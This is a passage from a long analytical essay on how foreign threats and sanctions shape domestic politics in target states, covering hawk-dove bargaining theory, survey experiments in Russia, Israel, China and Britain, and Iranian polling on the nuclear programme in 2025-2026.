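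Putnam expects negotiators to try to strengthen each other's standing at home, because a popular leader can get more agreements approved. In 1977, American officials worried that delay over the Panama Canal treaty endangered Omar Torrijos, because they thought a deal without him was probably impossible. In *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, Clare (2013) argues that a dove who faces a hawkish opposition also has more leverage in negotiations, since a foreign government that refuses him concessions may soon have to deal with a hawkish successor.

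Talks between the International Monetary Fund and Italy in 1977 show that help of this kind can fail. The Fund's first demands for austerity provoked the unions and left-wing parties. Its negotiator then consulted them directly and added long-term investment and economic recovery to the proposal, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but according to Putnam their support collapsed when the party's moderate and doctrinaire factions came into conflict.

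Putnam's theory mostly leaves out direct links between domestic groups in different states. Jeffrey Knopf addressed this gap in *Beyond Two-Level Games* (1993), an article on the American and Soviet talks over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He distinguished contacts between officials of different governments, between private groups in different states, and from one state's leaders to another state's public. Protests in Western Europe gave allied governments a reason to press Washington for negotiations. Soviet leaders appealed to the same public but could not stop the deployment of American missiles, which began in 1983.

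Moderates in rival states can also influence each other less publicly, through contacts between scientists. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how American and Soviet scientists who met at conferences developed shared arguments for arms control and took them back to their governments. He found that the results depended partly on the structure of each state. The centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways in, but a scientist who had access to the leader could see an idea become policy quickly. American scientists could reach their government more easily, but people who disagreed could also obstruct them more easily. Such alliances therefore depend on who holds power in the more closed state. A Soviet physicist with a good argument against a weapon could do little with it until a receptive leader took office, as happened in the mid-1980s.

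### How contacts become evidence of disloyalty

Contact with foreigners gives moderates information and arguments, but it also makes it easier for their opponents to accuse them of serving foreign interests. In 1982, as a movement for a nuclear weapons freeze spread in the United States, President Ronald Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken the country had inspired it. Soviet support for disarmament campaigns abroad made such charges easier to believe, whatever the protesters thought.

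A more damaging case began in 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco to press its claims against French expansion there. The French premier, Joseph Caillaux, wanted a settlement and negotiated with Berlin through private intermediaries without telling his foreign minister. Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco in return for territory in central Africa. French officials had deciphered German telegrams that mentioned the secret talks, and when the talks became public in January 1912, Caillaux resigned. Raymond Poincaré, who took a firmer line towards Germany, replaced him.

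Caillaux probably could not have settled so quickly through the foreign ministry, which distrusted his policy, and that is why the secrecy did so much harm. A moderate tends to need private contacts most when his colleagues oppose him, which is also when exposure will hurt him most. Foreign threats make this worse. A meeting with a rival's officials may pass for ordinary diplomacy in quiet times, but under an ultimatum a critic can call it collusion with the enemy.

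A foreign government that wants to help a moderate in a rival state takes a risk if it praises him openly. It can help him more by making a concession that he can claim as his own achievement. For example, a Chinese scientist who urged limits on AI after meeting American colleagues would gain little from an American official's endorsement.

### Why hawks can sometimes make peace

The gains for hardliners described so far seemed to make agreement less likely, but Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to China suggests that a hardliner can sometimes make agreement easier. Nixon had built his early career on anti-communism, and he became the first American president to visit communist China. Some argue that a dove would have faced ruinous accusations of weakness for making the same trip.

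*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) defines hawks as leaders who favour coercion or confrontation and doves as those who favour cooperation and compromise. These labels describe a leader's general outlook, so they don't exactly match the division between hardliners and moderates. Nixon, for example, had a reputation as a hawk but was willing to bargain with China in 1972.

The usual explanation for the hawk's advantage is that leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do. When a dove proposes peace, voters can't tell whether conditions are right or whether he would have proposed it anyway. A hawk prefers confrontation, so his proposal suggests that the case for peace is strong.

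In an invented example, an agreement would serve the country in 40 out of 100 situations. A dove proposes one in all 40 of these and also in 45 of the other 60. A hawk proposes one in 24 of the 40 and in 3 of the 60. A voter who knows only the leader's reputation should give the dove's proposal a 47 per cent chance of being sound and the hawk's an 89 per cent chance. If proposals need better than even odds to win approval, the hawk's will pass and the dove's will fail.

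| Who must approve | Agreements under a dove | Agreements under a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who know only the leader's reputation | none | 24 sound, 3 unsound |
| Officials who can judge the terms themselves | 40 sound | 24 sound |
| Nobody | 40 sound, 45 unsound | 24 sound, 3 unsound |

The hawk has an advantage only in the first row, and even there he misses 16 of the 40 chances for a good agreement because he doesn't propose one.

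*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) presents a formal model in which two distrustful states find out over two periods whether they can cooperate. In one of them, voters watch the first period and then choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party. When trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, cooperation is most likely to begin under a moderate hawk, a leader from the more hawkish party whose own preferences are moderate. Doves are better at getting the other state to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it.

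Survey evidence supports the domestic half of the argument. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) found in a series of experiments that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see the hawk as a moderate for doing so. Good Authority, a political science website, described one such experiment about an American president and China. Compared with keeping the status quo, a conciliatory gesture raised disapproval for both types of president, by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk.

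The foreign audience reacts differently. In later experiments by Mattes and Weeks, Americans read about a Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic. They generally thought the gesture less sincere if he had a reputation as a hawk, and closing more bases did not narrow the gap. When Russia was the stronger power in the region, his reputation mattered only if he closed enough bases to reverse the local balance of power.

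### Can a deal survive when hardliners gain power?

Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage exists mainly in democracies. An autocrat doesn't need to persuade voters. He may answer to senior officials, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge an agreement themselves, so a hawkish reputation adds little. His own desire for peace matters instead, and doves want peace more than hawks do. The most promising pair is a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

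Goldfien's cases suggest that each side understood this. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and encouraged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president, since Reagan could make an agreement last. Reagan apparently never worried that Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev from carrying out an agreement. Gorbachev also helped Reagan with American voters, and by the end of 1987 twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably. But both of Goldfien's main cases ended in success and had the same pairing of leaders, so they can't show how often other pairings fail. He also says that autocratic hawks can sometimes make peace.

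If Goldfien is right, the Nixon example is least reassuring in the disputes where people most often cite it. Iran, Iraq, Libya, China and the Soviet Union were not democracies in which a hawk had to win over voters. If a threat had replaced a dove with a hawk in one of these governments, it would have removed the leader most willing to deal, with little benefit in return.

That conclusion may be too strong, because besides offering information, a hawk is harder for his colleagues to accuse of disloyalty. Ghalibaf's IRGC record gave him some protection in the June talks that a career diplomat lacked. Goldfien's account also assumes that an autocratic dove can sideline his opponents. Gorbachev removed his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but Pezeshkian, who ranks below the supreme leader, reportedly had to accept Zolghadr. Where armed factions can block an agreement, a leader they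 trust may have a better chance of reaching one than a dove.

The hawk still has to want the agreement, and Schultz's result depends on the hawk having moderate preferences. A threat could promote such a hawk, but it could equally promote people who gain from confrontation. Mattes and Weeks studied leaders who chose to make a conciliatory gesture. A hawk who gives in to an ultimatum provides weaker evidence that the deal is wise, because fear would explain his decision just as well.

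France's agreement with Germany survived the fall of the man who negotiated it. The Senate ratified it in February 1912, when Poincaré was premier. But the text was already finished when he took office, and France's policy towards Germany hardened in the following years.

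## Survey experiments on threats and sanctions

The loop between rival states starts only if a threat changes the minds of people who were undecided. Historical cases seldom show this directly, because a crisis changes many things at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of a threat with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their political views, so any difference in their answers must come from the wording or from chance.

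Suppose researchers give 1,000 people a story about a dispute over a weapons programme, and in half the copies the rival state threatens sanctions. Suppose also that 57 per cent of those who read about the threat want to keep the programme, against 50 per cent of the others. The threat seems to have added 7 points. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6 points about one time in 20. Researchers report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they found if the wording had made no difference, and usually treat values below .05 as statistically significant.

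Survey experiments measure only stated preferences. Respondents who choose war risk nothing by doing so, and the dispute is often hypothetical. Many of these surveys take place in democracies, while the governments that face threats over strategic programmes are mostly autocracies. The surveys also cannot show whether a minister would lose his post.

### Why people resist a threat

Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist a demand because it threatens one's freedom to choose. A pupil whose school bans phones may want his phone more than he did before the ban. In *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman used survey experiments to argue that a threat itself provokes reactance, which gives people a motive to refuse on top of more familiar ones, such as the fear that yielding will invite further demands. If they are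 right, the cost of yielding (the s in the inequality v + p·c ≥ s) doesn't depend entirely on who is watching, because an official could resent a private ultimatum too.

Health researchers have also studied reactance, but their findings on how it affects persuasion conflict, which led Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) to pool 35 studies with 10,658 participants in *Words that trigger*. In a survey and three experiments in the United States, *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* found that a requirement made people more willing to get vaccinated than a free choice did, even if they were prone to reactance. People may dislike an order and still obey it, but complying with a vaccination rule doesn't give a foreign enemy a victory, so the result may not carry over to threats between states.

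Honour and reputation are another possible motive. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) gave an online sample of Americans a story about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Of those who read the basic version, 40 per cent were willing to use military force to back up American claims, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about an attack on the US military.

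An attack might harden attitudes only because people learn from it that the rival is more hostile than they had thought. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a version in which the planes flew dangerously close and then either narrowly missed each other or collided, killing the American pilot. Both groups held similar beliefs about China's intentions and strength, but readers of the collision story wanted more escalation (p = .002) and would accept larger economic losses (p = .044). When the pilot instead died in a storm on a routine patrol, respondents did not become more resolved on any of four measures.

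A death hardened attitudes only when it happened in a confrontation. This result supports an explanation based on honour and reputation, though the researchers call their evidence for it suggestive. Because the result concerns a killing, it is weaker evidence about threats. An open attack is the kind of pressure from a rival that most resembles the story the Americans read. Sabotage that killed engineers might provoke people in the same way if the public heard about it, but sabotage that only damaged machines might not.

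People may also resist a threat because it changes what they think a concession is worth. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, tested this by surveying Chinese internet users about China's exchange rate, which American officials had long accused Beijing of holding down to help its exporters. They considered whether an American threat changed people's material interests, aroused their national identity or taught them who would win and lose from a new policy. They found strong support for the last explanation, which suggests that threats can reduce support for policy change because people revise their beliefs about who gains from it.

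A person with no firm view on the exchange rate might reason that if Washington wants the change badly enough to threaten China, the change must be good for Americans and bad for the Chinese. This inference lowers v, the value of the deal itself, in the inequality but doesn't change s. It is therefore harder to avoid than humiliation, since keeping a threat private spares a minister embarrassment but doesn't stop his colleagues from drawing the same conclusion. Similar reasoning could apply to strategic programmes. If a rival is willing to take risks to stop a project, officials who doubted its value may decide that it matters more than they had thought.

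Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, draw on three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. They argue that one country's protectionist measures make the public in the targeted country less supportive of free trade in general, including trade with countries that took no such measures.

### Did sanctions rally Russians?

In March 2014 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea, and President Vladimir Putin's approval ratings rose sharply at about the same time. Many observers credited the sanctions. Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, tried to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the annexation of Crimea, using nationally representative surveys of 2,000 Russians in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017. Respondents rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 (very negative)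 to 5 (very positive), some after hearing a short reminder of the sanctions. The table gives the average rating in each group.

| What respondents heard first | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The US has imposed sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The EU has imposed sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| The US imposed sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

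The American sanctions alone seem to have made no difference. The rating fell by 0.12 in the first survey and rose by 0.12 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. But each survey's estimate is imprecise. The January gain had a p-value of .24, so by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.3. Together, the surveys make a large rally unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

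Mentioning Crimea raised the rating by 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with the group that got no reminder. That is 9 per cent of the scale's length, though Frye's article describes it as 36 percentage points. He concluded that Russians had rallied around the annexation, and that sanctions seem to cause rallies only because governments tend to incur them for popular acts, such as developing nuclear weapons.

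His comparison supports a narrower conclusion. He compared reminders of sanctions that left out Crimea with reminders that mentioned it, so the rise could come from the popularity of the annexation or from anger that foreigners were punishing Russia for it. Which of these caused it matters a good deal for a threat against a popular weapons programme, because such a threat always names the programme. A reminder also cannot reproduce the first shock of sanctions, because by 2016 Russians had lived with them for more than two years, and even people who heard no reminder knew about them.

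The average also hides differences between groups. In *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia*, Frye (2019) reports that people who already distrusted Putin, or who had recently suffered economic difficulty, lowered their support for the government when they heard about the sanctions. Sanctions also lowered ratings of the United States and the EU among Putin's supporters, but not among sceptics. Each camp seems to have blamed the side it already disliked. These subgroups are smaller than the full samples, and comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

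Frye suggested that the sanctions may have caused no rally because they targeted firms and individuals involved in the annexation or the subversion of eastern Ukraine, and spared most of the public. A broader embargo, which he did not test, might have been easier for the Kremlin to use to rally support.

### A small penalty and a large one in Israel

In 2015 the European Union decided to label goods produced in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. The labels were a mild economic penalty that also expressed a judgement about the territory. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. This part of the research followed a real event that reached the whole country, without random assignment, so its evidence of cause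 and effect is weaker than an experiment's.

One survey experiment varied the type of sanction and the country or group imposing it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if a country or group they saw as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott. The researchers describe this scenario as extreme and unlikely.

The Israeli study seems to show a stronger backlash than the Russian one, partly because Frye asked Russians how they rated their leaders, while Grossman and his colleagues asked Israelis what policy they wanted. A Russian could have become more determined to keep Crimea without thinking any better of the Kremlin. The policy question matters more to a negotiator, because people can dislike their government and still punish a minister who makes concessions.

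### When explicit threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran an experiment on nuclear weapons that launch automatically, which governments could build with artificial intelligence. The respondents were British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. They read that Russia had invaded Estonia and had warned NATO countries not to take certain military steps to help Estonia. Some read an ambiguous warning, and others read an explicit nuclear threat, with the weapons either under human control or set to launch automatically.

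Explicit nuclear threats seemed more believable than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence in all three samples, though it was inconsistent, that automation made a threat more believable or more effective. They explain this with Schelling's idea that handing control to a machine makes a threat easier to believe, because a human leader may lose his nerve before starting a nuclear war and a machine won't.

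Compared with ambiguous threats, the automated threats also made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, want higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The same people could therefore become more willing to yield over Estonia and more determined to arm. A government can do both in that scenario, but the two reactions conflict when a rival demands that a state limit its own weapons programme.

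The experiment compares one kind of threat with another, so it doesn't show how Britons would have answered without any threat. The Russian demand was also relatively easy to meet, since Britain only had to refrain from acting. Schwartz and Horowitz note that scholars generally consider it harder to make a state act than to make it hold back, because everyone can see that a state that acts has given in. A government that dismantles centrifuges or closes a laboratory faces this greater embarrassment.

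Whether respondents expect relief may matter as much as how much harm they expect. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* reports a national survey experiment on Americans' responses to a hypothetical coercive dispute with China. The results support the argument that a threat needs a believable promise of restraint if the target complies. Power makes the threat more convincing but the promise less so, so strong states need a reputation for restraint. Frye's January survey offers slight evidence for the same point. One group heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions once he took office, and it rated the United States 0.31 higher on average than the group with no reminder. Some of that difference may reflect feelings about Trump, since the prompt named him. The survey also measured goodwill and did not ask these respondents to give anything up.

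### What changes the response

| Study and country | Pressure | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues, United States | Attack in a dispute with China | Harder: willingness to use force 64%, against 40% |
| Grossman and colleagues, Israel | EU labels on West Bank goods | Harder: more support for hardline policies |
| Gueorguiev and colleagues, China | US threats over the exchange rate | Harder: evidence of less support for policy change |
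| Frye, Russia | Reminder of US or EU sanctions alone | No clear change in support for the leadership |
| Frye, Russia | Reminder of US sanctions over Crimea | Support for the leadership up 0.36 on a five-point scale |
| Grossman and colleagues, Israel | Full boycott by a key ally | Softer: support for concessions |
| Schwartz and Horowitz, Britain | Explicit Russian nuclear threat, compared with an ambiguous one | Softer on the demand; automated threats also raised support for military spending |

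Opinion softened only when respondents faced a total boycott or nuclear war. Milder pressure hardened opinion or left it unchanged. That fits the inequality, because a small penalty adds little to the expected harm but can still make yielding humiliating. However, the studies also differed in country and issue, with Israelis asked about land and the Chinese about a currency, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a comparison within any one study.

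The sender's identity seems to matter. The Israeli result agrees with Putnam's conjecture that pressure from an adversary is more likely to backfire, but Israelis conceded to an ally only when its pressure was severe. The British respondents conceded to Russia, which shows that an adversary's threat can also work if it is frightening enough.

The role of sovereignty is harder to judge. Territorial disputes over the West Bank and Crimea both produced a strong reaction, but Gueorguiev and his colleagues also found resistance on a technical economic question, without much sign that national identity explained it. A national weapons programme could provoke both kinds of response, and some Iranians treat theirs as sacred. Criticism without a penalty seems to have less effect. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that Chinese internet users were outwardly incensed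 by foreign criticism of their country's values but unlikely to change their views on relations with the United States.

Frye's subgroup results suggest that prior opposition to the government also matters. If sanctions push a government's critics and supporters further apart, the political result depends on which group has more influence, and in Russia the critics had very little.

These experiments are least informative about secrecy, because respondents learn of a threat by reading about it. Officials would receive a private ultimatum, but few studies survey them. The survey of British members of parliament is a partial exception. The members differed from the public on one point, in that automation made ordinary citizens, but not members, think an accidental nuclear launch more likely.

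### Does public anger bind an autocrat?

Even a clear change in opinion may have little effect on policy in a state without competitive elections. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* reports that Chinese scholars disagree about this. Some see popular nationalism as a force that leaders have to satisfy, while others think officials manipulate it through propaganda to serve policies they have already chosen.

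Experiments in China give some support to both views. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports two of them, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. A Chinese leader can therefore sound tough and still back down if he avoids a specific commitment.

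In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when leaders draw attention to a foreign provocation. They used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers divide people into groups. They argue that the public doesn't automatically rally behind a leader who invokes a provocation, and that the leader faces more disapproval if he then fails to act toughly, even when the provocation is old or exaggerated.

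If so, a government that controls the news can partly choose how far it binds itself. It can play down a foreign threat if it wants to settle, or publicise the threat and then point to the angry public if it wants to refuse. It has less choice when the threatening government makes its ultimatum in public, because word may spread despite the censors.

Leaders can also calm the public after a crisis begins. Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* tests ways of doing so in a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The responses suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure by promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing what a conflict would cost China's development. In each case the leader can present restraint as his own decision or as a response to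 a neutral body, rather than as giving in to a threat. A foreign government that wants a concession would do well to avoid a public ultimatum, which makes all of these explanations less believable.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* warns that survey respondents in China may censor themselves. Random assignment helps if every group is equally cautious, but a threat could make respondents more careful to sound patriotic. The scenarios also concern disputes over territory. A demand to limit a weapons or technology programme might provoke less anger, since ordinary people know less about it, or more anger if the government has made the programme a symbol of national pride.

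Public approval is only one of an autocrat's concerns. Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found that their attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, with internet users and elites more hawkish than the general public. A leader who has calmed the public may still face colleagues who want to refuse foreign demands, and those colleagues can cite any remaining anger. Araghchi's trouble in April 2026 came from such rivals inside the regime, and no survey of ordinary Iranians could have measured the threat they posed to his policy.

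## Public opinion under threat and attachment to national programmes

Iranians have faced foreign threats over their nuclear programme for more than two decades and lived through two wars in 2025 and 2026. Pollsters questioned them before and after, but a change in their answers may come from the threat, the economy, or how freely people felt able to talk.

### The rally effect

The rally effect is a rise in public support for the government during a foreign threat or attack. The political scientist John Mueller described it in a 1970 article on the popularity of American presidents from Truman to Johnson. He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, directly involved the United States and its president, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused, so the outbreak of a war would qualify but a slow build-up of troops wouldn't. He expected the effect to wear off, and he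 found that presidents lost popularity as more time passed since the last such event.

Later research found that most rallies are small. In 1993 Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that, on average, the president's approval rating did not change. Even major operations in severe, widely reported crises added only 2 or 3 points. The famous rallies are exceptions. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 to 86 per cent within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jimmy Carter's rose from about 32 to about 60 per cent after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. By the following summer it had fallen back to the low thirties, and he lost the 1980 election.

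One explanation for rallies is patriotism. People under attack identify more strongly with their country, and the president represents it. Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro proposed another explanation, that the president's rating rises because the news contains little criticism of him. Early in a crisis the government has most of the information and opposition politicians hold back. When they start to speak out again, his rating falls. In 2001 William Baker and Oneal found that the size of a rally depended heavily on press coverage, support from both parties and how the White House presented the crisis, which fits the second explanation better.

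In Iran the opposition's silence may not be voluntary. *Humiliation and Transformation*, an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, cites human rights groups' reports that the authorities arrested over 20,000 people after the war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. When reformists urged the government to halt enrichment voluntarily in exchange for sanctions relief, the supreme leader's office and media linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps called the idea treasonous. If a poll taken in those conditions showed a rally, the cause could be patriotism, fear, or the lack of anyone arguing the other side.

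### A decade of telephone polls

The longest series of polls on the programme comes from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), a University of Maryland centre that has surveyed Iranians since 2014, often with the Canadian firm IranPoll doing the fieldwork. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports a telephone survey of about 1,000 people in September and October 2025, roughly three months after the strikes. The table uses CISSM's trend tables of the same title (2025), and a dash means that they give no figure for that date.

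| Survey | Calls developing the nuclear programme "very important" | Wants atomic bombs as well as nuclear power | Very favourable view of Javad Zarif |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 85% | – | 56% |
| January 2018 | 75% | – | 36% |
| September 2021 | 72% | – | 20% |
| July 2022 | – | 36% | – |
| March 2024 | 74% | 41% | – |
| October 2024 | – | 47% | 14% |
| October 2025 | 73% | 51% | 11% |

Zarif was the foreign minister who negotiated the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. His rating is a rough guide to the agreement's reputation, though other things affected it too. It had already dropped 20 points by January 2018, four months before Trump withdrew from the agreement. By then, the share of Iranians who called the economy "very bad" had risen from 21 per cent in May 2015 to 41 per cent.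 Zarif seems to have lost support because the promised benefits did not reach people, even while the deal was in force.

The share of Iranians who called the nuclear programme very important barely moved after 2018, so bombing did not make it more important to them. Support for nuclear weapons, however, rose by 15 points in three years. About 10 of those points came before June 2025, during the war in Gaza and the first direct exchanges of fire between Iran and Israel. The last 5 points are only slightly more than the difference chance would often produce between two samples of this size. Religious objections weakened over a longer period. In 2014, 71 per cent said that nuclear weapons were against the teachings of Islam, the official position of the supreme leader, and by 2025 only 47 per cent did.

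Iranians had predicted their reaction to an attack fairly well. In March 2024, 80 per cent said that Iran should rebuild or expand its nuclear activities if the United States attacked them. After the real attack, 84 per cent said so, but the share who wanted expansion fell from 63 to 56 per cent.

### A rally for the country more than for its leaders

Gallagher and colleagues saw notable signs of a rally in autumn 2025, strongest on defence. The share of respondents who called the missile programme very important rose from 74 per cent in March 2024 to 81 per cent, and 72 per cent concluded from the war that Iran must become much better armed, even if that provoked other countries. Leaders gained much less. Between October 2024 and October 2025, favourable views of President Pezeshkian fell from 69 to 65 per cent, while Araghchi's rose from 57 to 62 and Ghalibaf's from 55 to 56. The tables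 show no survey between those dates, so a larger rally could have occurred and faded during the summer.

The survey also found support for the nuclear programme among people hostile to the government. About 22 per cent of respondents, roughly 200 people, said that Iranians are generally afraid to voice political opinions. Only 6 per cent of this group trusted the authorities, yet 60 per cent wanted Iran to rebuild or expand its nuclear programme. A foreign government may therefore be wrong about many Iranians who dislike their rulers if it assumes they will welcome pressure on the programme.

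Support for the programme also left room for negotiation. Only 22 per cent wanted to accept European demands for talks, inspections and disclosure to avoid renewed United Nations sanctions, while 73 per cent wanted assurances against another attack first. But 77 per cent said temporary limits like those in the JCPOA were acceptable or could be, as did 62 per cent of those who wanted bombs. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that some of those who wanted bombs may support them as a bargaining position. If so, part of the apparent hardening is a negotiating stance that would ease under acceptable terms.

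### Why telephone and online polls disagree

An online survey by the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, produced very different results. Of 31,450 people surveyed in Iran in June 2026, after the second war, only 27 per cent agreed that Iran should build nuclear weapons, and 59 per cent disagreed (Maleki 2026, *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*). The survey took place eight months and another war after the Maryland survey, and the questions differed. Maryland's respondents chose between nuclear power and bombs, nuclear power alone, and no programme, so some may have picked the first option because it sounded like the strongest programme.

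The two organisations' results also differed when they polled at about the same time. In September 2025, according to Iran International, 51 per cent of GAMAAN's respondents thought that Israel had succeeded and achieved its objectives in the June war. In the Maryland survey, only 37 per cent thought it probable that the war ended because Israel and the United States had achieved all their goals. The word "all" makes the Maryland statement harder to agree with, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

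The pollsters reach different people. Maryland's interviewers call random landlines, and about half of the people they try to interview take part. Those who distrust a stranger asking about politics can hang up. GAMAAN recruits through tools that get around internet censorship, mainly one called Psiphon. By the figures Maleki cites, 85 per cent of Iranians use the internet and 84 per cent of those use such tools, so GAMAAN cannot reach around three in ten Iranians this way, and others see the survey link but ignore it.

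GAMAAN's raw sample was 77 per cent male and 68 per cent university-educated, and only 8 per cent were under 30, against 28 per cent of the literate population aged 15 and over. Maleki corrected for this by counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily, so each young respondent counted for about three and a half people. The weighting reduced the effective sample to 6,211. It used age, sex, education, province and urban or rural residence, but not politics. People who open a survey in a censorship-evading app may think differently from demographically similar people who wouldn't.

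Fear affects the telephone polls more, because an interviewer hears each answer. Gallagher and colleagues tested this with a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual views. Half the sample heard a list of four groups, such as neighbours and journalists, and said only how many they trusted. The other half heard the same list with "authorities of the Islamic Republic" added. The first half trusted 1.35 groups on average and the second 1.79, and the difference of 0.44 implies that about 44 per cent trusted the authorities. A second list gave about 47 per cent. When asked directly, 52 per cent said they trusted the authorities.

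That suggests that fear or politeness added 5 to 8 points to expressed trust. The estimate is rough because each list result has a margin of error of around 10 points. The list method also can't correct for people who refuse the call, who may be the most frightened. Fear affects anonymous online surveys too. A quarter of GAMAAN's respondents preferred not to say whether they had joined the street protests of January 2026.

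Maleki's own check on his method is hard to interpret. He repeated questions from a 2020 face-to-face survey of Iranians and got similar answers about family, friends and work. But 69 per cent of the face-to-face respondents had said religion was very important in their lives, compared with only 22 per cent of his. The gap could mean that people hid their views from the interviewers in 2020, since Maleki treats religion as a sensitive subject in Iran, or that his recruits were less religious than other Iranians. Neither pollster's overall percentages are very reliable on political questions. Changes within one series, or contrasts between groups in the same survey, are safer evidence.

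### Opinion after the 2026 war

GAMAAN's surveys show no rally behind the government in 2026. The share of respondents who saw regime change as a precondition for any improvement rose from 41 per cent in September 2025 to 47 per cent in June 2026. Respondents split evenly on whether the American and Israeli attack was "military aggression against Iran", with 42 per cent on each side, and 60 per cent were pleased that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic.

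The war seems to have reduced support for foreign intervention somewhat. In all, 38 per cent said they had favoured it before the war and still did, 8 per cent had turned against it and 4 per cent had come to support it. GAMAAN asked about both periods in June, about ten weeks after the fighting had paused, so the pre-war views are recalled from memory. GAMAAN could have missed a brief rally during the bombing, because it depends on people being online and the government shut down the internet for 88 days over the protests and the war.

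### How enrichment became a national symbol

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, to make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The process has no obvious emotional appeal, but Iran's leaders gave it one by tying it to an older grievance. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, which a British company had controlled, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had championed the policy, became prime minister. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 American and British intelligence helped to overthrow Mossadegh.

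In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) quote J. Afary's view that the Iranian government made "a conscious effort" to link the nuclear dispute to the struggle to nationalise oil under Mossadegh. To people who accept this link, a demand to stop enriching uranium looks like another foreign attempt to keep Iran from developing its own resources, and anyone in Tehran who agrees to it looks like those who helped overthrow Mossadegh.

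Officials also called the programme an "inalienable right", a phrase from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises such a right to peaceful nuclear energy, though the United States disputes that this includes enrichment. Giving up something it has called a right can be harder for a government than selling or closing a factory for a good price, because opponents can ask which right it will give up next.

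The Iranian government continued to use religious and national symbols under foreign pressure. In 2010 a minister compared sanctions to the boycott that non-Muslim Arabs had imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers. After the June 2025 war, the IRGC's cultural branch depicted Arash, an archer from pre-Islamic legend, launching missiles at Israel. FPRI describes this as a turn towards nationalism by a regime whose religious appeal was failing, and says that many Iranians did not believe the propaganda.

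Responses to the Maryland survey fit the idea of enrichment as a right. Limits like those in the JCPOA were unacceptable to 21 per cent of respondents if they would expire after some years, but to 57 per cent if they would be permanent, and 75 per cent rejected a permanent end to enrichment. Permanent limits would mean giving up the right rather than suspending it. An expiry date also has a practical appeal, since 71 per cent doubted that the United States would keep its side of any agreement.

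### Iranians who would not trade the programme

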